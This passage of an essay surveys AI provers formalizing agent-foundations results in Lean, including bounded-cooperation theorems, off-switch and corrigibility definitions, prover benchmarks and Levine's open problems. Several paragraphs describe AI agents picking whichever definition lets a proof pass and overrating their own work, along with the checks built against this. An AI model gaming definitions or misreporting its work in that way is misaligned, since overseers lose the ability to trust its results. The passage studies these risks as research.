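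The counter-argument is that writing a formal definition exposes disagreements early, while they are still easy to resolve. There is good evidence for this. One of the seven *Annals* papers with missing assumptions allowed polynomials in zero variables, for which its theorem is false, and this came to light only when the theorem was stated formally. Duclaux and colleagues had to choose a specific proof system for Lean, which showed that their result about DupocBot and CupodBot depends on that choice. And when the proof that every off switch works takes only one line in Lean, readers can see that the definition may not say what was meant, a warning they don't get from the prose definition.

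However, Lean requires an author to choose a definition but not to defend it. An AI agent formalizing an ambiguous term can pick whichever reading lets the proof go through, and later users may import the result without knowing there was a choice. Li's continuity axiom shows that a formal definition can also hide a mistake, because the finished proof makes the definition look settled.

Researchers who disagree about a definition can formalize both versions and prove how they are related. The two competing definitions of a modal agent's rank would be an easy place to start. A short Lean file could contain both definitions and examples where they differ, such as FairBot. Anyone stating a theorem about rank would then have to specify which definition they are using.

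## What automated provers have done with results of this kind

Automated provers have worked on agent foundations, mainly on matches between programs that search for proofs about each other. For *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, people first wrote Lean proofs of the outcomes of all 45 pairings among its nine programs. A pipeline of AI agents then attempted the same theorems and proved 40 without help. The pipeline can also turn an ordinary-language description of a strategy into Lean theorems about how that strategy fares.

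The paper's abstract doesn't identify the five theorems the pipeline missed. All five had manual proofs, so they were neither false nor open. The test was fairly easy in other ways too, because people had already settled the definitions and knew every theorem was provable, and the pipeline used the library they had built to prove them.

### Who wrote the Lean code

For the much larger version of November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues left most of the Lean writing to AI agents. The history of the code shows where the effort went:

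| Step | Days with commits | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| The proof system, the evaluator, and a bounded Löb theorem with one unproved assumption | 4 | 23,000 |
| A proof of that assumption | 5 | 96,000 |
| Outcomes of matches between twelve programs | 8 | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information about each other | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reorganization, a check of the axioms, and a reading guide | 5 | 6,000 |

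The commits, or saved sets of changes, fall on 23 different days over about two months, and one of those days counts towards two steps.

The first step included a Lean proof that two DupocBots cooperate, provided that the proof system S can verify its own proofs with polynomial overhead. This assumption is a harder version of D3, and even ordinary D3 was beyond the scope of Bailitis's 2024 thesis. Proving the assumption took five days of commits, after which the cooperation theorem held without assuming it.

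That step comes to about 19,000 lines per day with a commit, more than anyone could read. People only need to read the definitions and statements, which Duclaux and colleagues designed themselves. They also made it hard for an agent to skip a difficult match. Each outcome theorem follows a fixed template. Whenever Lean compiles the project, an automatic check confirms that every pair of programs in the experiments has either a proved outcome or an explicit statement of what the outcome depends on.

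Some of the theorems were new, such as the one about DupocBot and CupodBot. But Duclaux and colleagues report that they used AI to check mathematical arguments, not to propose hypotheses or set the direction of the research, so their project is better evidence that agents can carry out a very long proof than that they can come up with the idea for one.

This project depends on the Foundation library, where Saitou and Noguchi developed their proofs of both incompleteness theorems and Solovay's theorem between 2023 and 2025 without any AI-generated code. The agents took two months, but they started with PA, the coding of proofs and the completeness theorem already in Lean, and might have needed much longer without them.

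When Saitou and Noguchi used Claude, they kept control of the strategy and the formal statements, as with Beklemishev's classification. They also gave directions for individual steps, such as induction on the structure of formulas. These inductions need no special idea. On paper, a logician writes out a few typical cases and leaves the rest to the reader, but Lean requires every case. Saitou and Noguchi saw little value in a person spending time writing them all out, so they delegated the work to Claude.

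In one experiment, they gave a language model more freedom, on the theorem that PA can't prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. In the first step of such a sequence, one writes the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, then replaces each 2 by 3 and subtracts 1. The next step replaces each 3 by 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 120 million digits.

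The generated code contains no `sorry` and no added axioms. It includes a version of PA with an infinitary rule, under which separate proofs of a statement for 0, 1, 2 and so on together prove it for all numbers. Saitou and Noguchi still don't count the theorem among their results, because they haven't finished checking the definitions and statements.

### Known proofs and new ones

Outside agent foundations, provers have handled much harder mathematics. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* collects difficult problems whose statements rely mostly on Mathlib's existing definitions, with perhaps a page of new ones. Anyone can propose a problem, and the organizers review its statement before accepting it. They prefer problems with a published proof. A tool called comparator checks each solution. The person who prepared many of the problems usually dropped any that Aristotle, a commercial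 AI prover, could solve from a single query.

On 23 November 2026, Axiom Prover led the lean-eval ranking with 264 solved problems. It belongs to Axiom Math, the company that produced the Lean proof of Aumann's theorem. Its solutions include proofs of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved on paper in 2025, and of the theorem that there are exactly 230 types of crystal symmetry in three dimensions. They also include a proof that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which had been an open question since the 1940s.

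The score is a limited measure of autonomous discovery. Any correct solution counts, so the ranking doesn't show how much computing time or human help a solution took, or whether the prover found the argument or translated a published one. Given the preference for problems with published proofs, most of the 264 are probably translations.

Most problems come with all their definitions, but in the "Jacobian challenge" the solver has to supply some of them. The Jacobian of a curve is a geometric object that is also a group, and number theorists use it to study the curve. The solver must define the Jacobian and the genus, a whole number that measures the curve's complexity, and prove that they have certain properties. The most important property is that, given a point P on the curve with coordinates in the chosen number system, any map from the curve to another object of the right kind must pass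 through the Jacobian in exactly one way if it sends P to zero.

This requirement determines the Jacobian of any curve that has a rational point, but it places no constraint on a curve without one. For example, the curve 3x³ + 4y³ + 5z³ = 0 has genus 1 and no rational points (x = y = z = 0 doesn't count as a point). A solver could declare that its genus is 0 and its Jacobian is a single point, and still satisfy every listed property. The list leaves such cases open even though algebraic geometers agree on what a Jacobian is. A list of properties for corrigibility would be harder to get right, because corrigibility has no agreed definition to compare the list with.

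The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is the most famous existing proof that AI has formalized in Lean. Anthropic completed the formalization in September 2026. According to *AIProver*, it took Claude eleven days and six billion output tokens (words or parts of words). That is more than 6,000 tokens per second on average, so many agents must have worked at the same time. Mathematicians supplied the target statements and stayed involved throughout. Experts who reviewed the code found that Claude was good at repairing individual proofs but bad at designing definitions and the connections between parts of the project.

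For Fermat's theorem, clumsy definitions make the code hard to reuse but don't affect what Lean has checked. The final statement needs only whole numbers:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c)
    (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The theorem's statement doesn't mention the elliptic curves and modular forms used in the proof, so errors in defining them can't change its meaning. A theorem about shutdown or corrigibility lacks this protection, because its statement has to mention the agent, the button and what it means to accept correction. Claude's weakness at writing definitions would matter much more for such a theorem.

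AI systems have also found new results that Lean then checked. AlphaProof Nexus edits drafts of Lean proofs, tests them and continues with the most promising ones. It resolved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, *LeanMarathon*, 2026). The system didn't have to decide what was worth proving, because the questions came from existing collections, but it still left more than 90% of each set unresolved.

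AI systems have done the same on a smaller scale in agent foundations, where they found the counterexample about natural latents and the proof that 1/4 is the best exponent in Kosoy's problem about copying and interleaving. Both questions involve only finite objects with standard definitions.

### Keeping a long formalization on course

A prover that can handle each lemma in a paper may still fail on the whole paper. Zhang and colleagues argue that a single agent working for many hours tends to drift away from the intended theorem, judges its own work too favourably and can't recover from early mistakes. One wrong definition may invalidate hours of later work. Their system therefore divides the job among agents with narrow tasks.

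The agents share a blueprint, which is a Lean file that lists all the lemmas and theorems. Each entry contains a formal statement, the same statement in ordinary mathematical language, a sketch of the proof, and references to the earlier results that it uses. At first every proof is a `sorry`. The work then proceeds as follows:

1. The *Blueprinter* reads the paper and drafts the blueprint. It tries to divide the argument so that, if one statement turns out to be wrong, few others have to change.
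2. For each main theorem, the *Target-Reviewer* compares the statement that the researchers supplied with the blueprint's text and with the Lean code. It can report a mismatch but can't edit anything.
3. The *Refiner* repairs problems that involve several entries. It alternates with the Target-Reviewer until the main statements pass.
4. Many *Workers* then run in parallel. Each gets one lemma whose prerequisites already have proofs, and either proves it or reports why it shouldn't be proved yet.

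An ordinary program checks every change before it enters the shared file. Among other things, it rejects a change if the written proof cites different lemmas from the ones the Lean proof uses.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on two 2026 papers about four of Erdős's problems. In three runs without human intervention, it proved all seven main theorems with no `sorry`, completing 258 lemmas and theorems along the way. For comparison, they ran Aristotle, which failed on both papers after tens of hours. People had written the target statements, and the papers already contained proofs, although the system has to handle gaps and errors in its sources. Two papers is a small sample, and the approach assumes that Lean's libraries already contain the theory a paper relies on.

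The method should suit bounded cooperation, which has a natural blueprint. The diagonal lemma and the bound on verifying proofs lead to the bounded Löb theorem, which leads to the outcome for two DupocBots. The method would help less with the off-switch game, because the Target-Reviewer would pass a Lean definition that faithfully copied the paper's faulty one.

Results are worse when the machine also has to write the statement. *AIProver* tests this on 771 passages, each with a theorem and its proof, that had no Lean version online to copy. Some come from a textbook on bounded arithmetic, the study of weak arithmetic theories whose proofs correspond to efficient computations. This is close to the logic behind DupocBot. A formalization counts as semantically correct only if it has exactly the assumptions and conclusion of the original theorem.

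| System | Semantically correct |
|---|---|
| AIProver alone | 36.7% |
| Codex alone | 34.1% |
| Codex with AIProver | 62.4% |
| Claude Code alone | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 79.8% |

Adding AIProver, which specializes in Lean, nearly doubled the success rates of two general-purpose coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The best combination cost only $1.55 per attempt, but even it failed on a fifth of the passages, which came from published mathematics with settled definitions.

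*AIProver* also cites ArXivLean, a test of 41 recent research theorems, of which no model had proved more than 20%. That is hard to reconcile with Axiom Prover's 264 solutions unless the conditions were very different. A team can spend days on one lean-eval problem and submit only what works, so the number it solves doesn't predict how often its prover will succeed on a new theorem.

### Which of Levine's problems a prover could start on

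In nearly all these cases somebody gave the machine a precise question, or at least a precise theorem in ordinary language. Levine's list of open problems in *Math for AI Safety* is a good place to see how often agent foundations can do the same. MAIS-01, on the cost of Löb's theorem in symbols, is the most promising, although its parts are not equally ready:

| Part of MAIS-01 | What is missing |
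|---|---|
| A polynomial bound with explicit constants | actual numbers in the statement |
| An explicit threshold for two bounded FairBots | an actual number in the statement |
| The least possible overhead | a proposed formula to prove or refute |
| How thresholds grow across a family of agents | a choice of family |

With the definitions of Duclaux and colleagues, one could give a prover the threshold question today. In simplified form:

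```lean
theorem explicit_cooperation (k : ℕ) (hk : 10 ^ 100 < k) :
    Plays (DupocBot k) (DupocBot k) .C := sorry
```

The number 10¹⁰⁰ is only a first guess, but the statement needs a specific number. Lean has already checked that *some* threshold exists, so proving that again would be useless. A person should choose the number, because a prover could define the threshold as the smallest number that works, and Lean would accept this definition even though nobody could calculate the number from it. If the prover succeeds, the person should try a smaller number. People lowered the constant in the theorem about natural latents step by step in a similar way.

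The polynomial bound needs the same care, because a proof that suitable constants exist might not give their values, and Levine wants to turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

The question about families of agents is less well defined. Levine asks whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions. If a family's thresholds grew exponentially, adding enough unused code to each program would make the growth polynomial. Someone has to decide which families are fair before a prover can give a meaningful answer.

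Formally stating MAIS-02, which is about recovering an agent's model of the world from a limited number of experiments, first requires a library for causal networks. The obvious formal statement, that enough experiments can achieve any desired accuracy, is false.

The medical example from earlier shows why. Treatment A cured 90% of patients without a hidden condition, and B worked only for those with it. An optimal agent switched to B when 60% of patients had the condition, which implied that B cured 60% of those patients. Suppose the agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible by up to 0.03. At the switching point, A cures 36% of all patients. B would cure 33% of all patients if its cure rate among those with the condition were 55%, and 39% if it were 65%. Either way the two treatments differ by 0.03, which the agent may ignore. Every rate from 55% to 65% therefore fits the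 agent's behaviour, and more experiments can't narrow the range.

Levine calls this range of possible models the identified set and suggests first calculating it for all two-variable diagrams. A prover could work on that after about a page of definitions. The question about the number of experiments is harder because each experiment shows only one action, and the agent may act at random. When half the patients have the condition, A cures 45% of all patients and B, at its 60% rate, cures 30%. An agent that chooses B one time in five loses only 0.03 on average, so one choice of B proves little.

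A formal version of MAIS-02 would also have to specify:

- how often the method is allowed to fail
- whether the experimenter can use earlier results to choose the next experiment
- whether the number of experiments may depend on the particular diagram

The last choice may determine whether the theorem is true. The original theorem holds for almost all diagrams, and a diagram very close to one of the exceptions might need an enormous number of experiments. A single bound for all diagrams might then be impossible.

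Levine's question of what an agent's goals and beliefs are doesn't have a formal version yet. He compares two possible definitions. In one, from economics, the agent has a utility function and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. In the other, from neuroscience, its goal is a probability distribution g over the observations it would like to receive. The surprise of an observation x is −log g(x), so unwanted observations are surprising. The agent minimizes its expected surprise minus the information it expects to gain about the world.

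These definitions can give opposite accounts of the same behaviour. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and the agent can lift the cup or leave it in place. Its goal distribution gives 0.4 to seeing the cup in place, 0.3 to seeing heads and 0.3 to seeing tails. Each action's score is its surprise minus the information it provides, and lower is better. Leaving the cup has a surprise of 1.32 bits and provides no information, so it scores 1.32. Lifting it has a surprise of 1.74 bits but provides one bit of information, so it scores 0.74. The agent therefore lifts the cup, even if it will never use what it learns. An economist watching would conclude that it prefers seeing the coin, although according to its goal distribution it most wants to see the cup in place.

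A prover could establish exactly how the definitions are related. For example, Levine notes that without the information term, the second definition becomes a special case of the first, in which utility is the sum of log g(x) over the agent's observations. With finitely many observations, proving this is a short calculation that Mathlib already supports. The proof wouldn't settle which definition to use for measuring an AI system's goals, because that depends partly on which one better predicts what real systems do in new situations, and this requires experiments.
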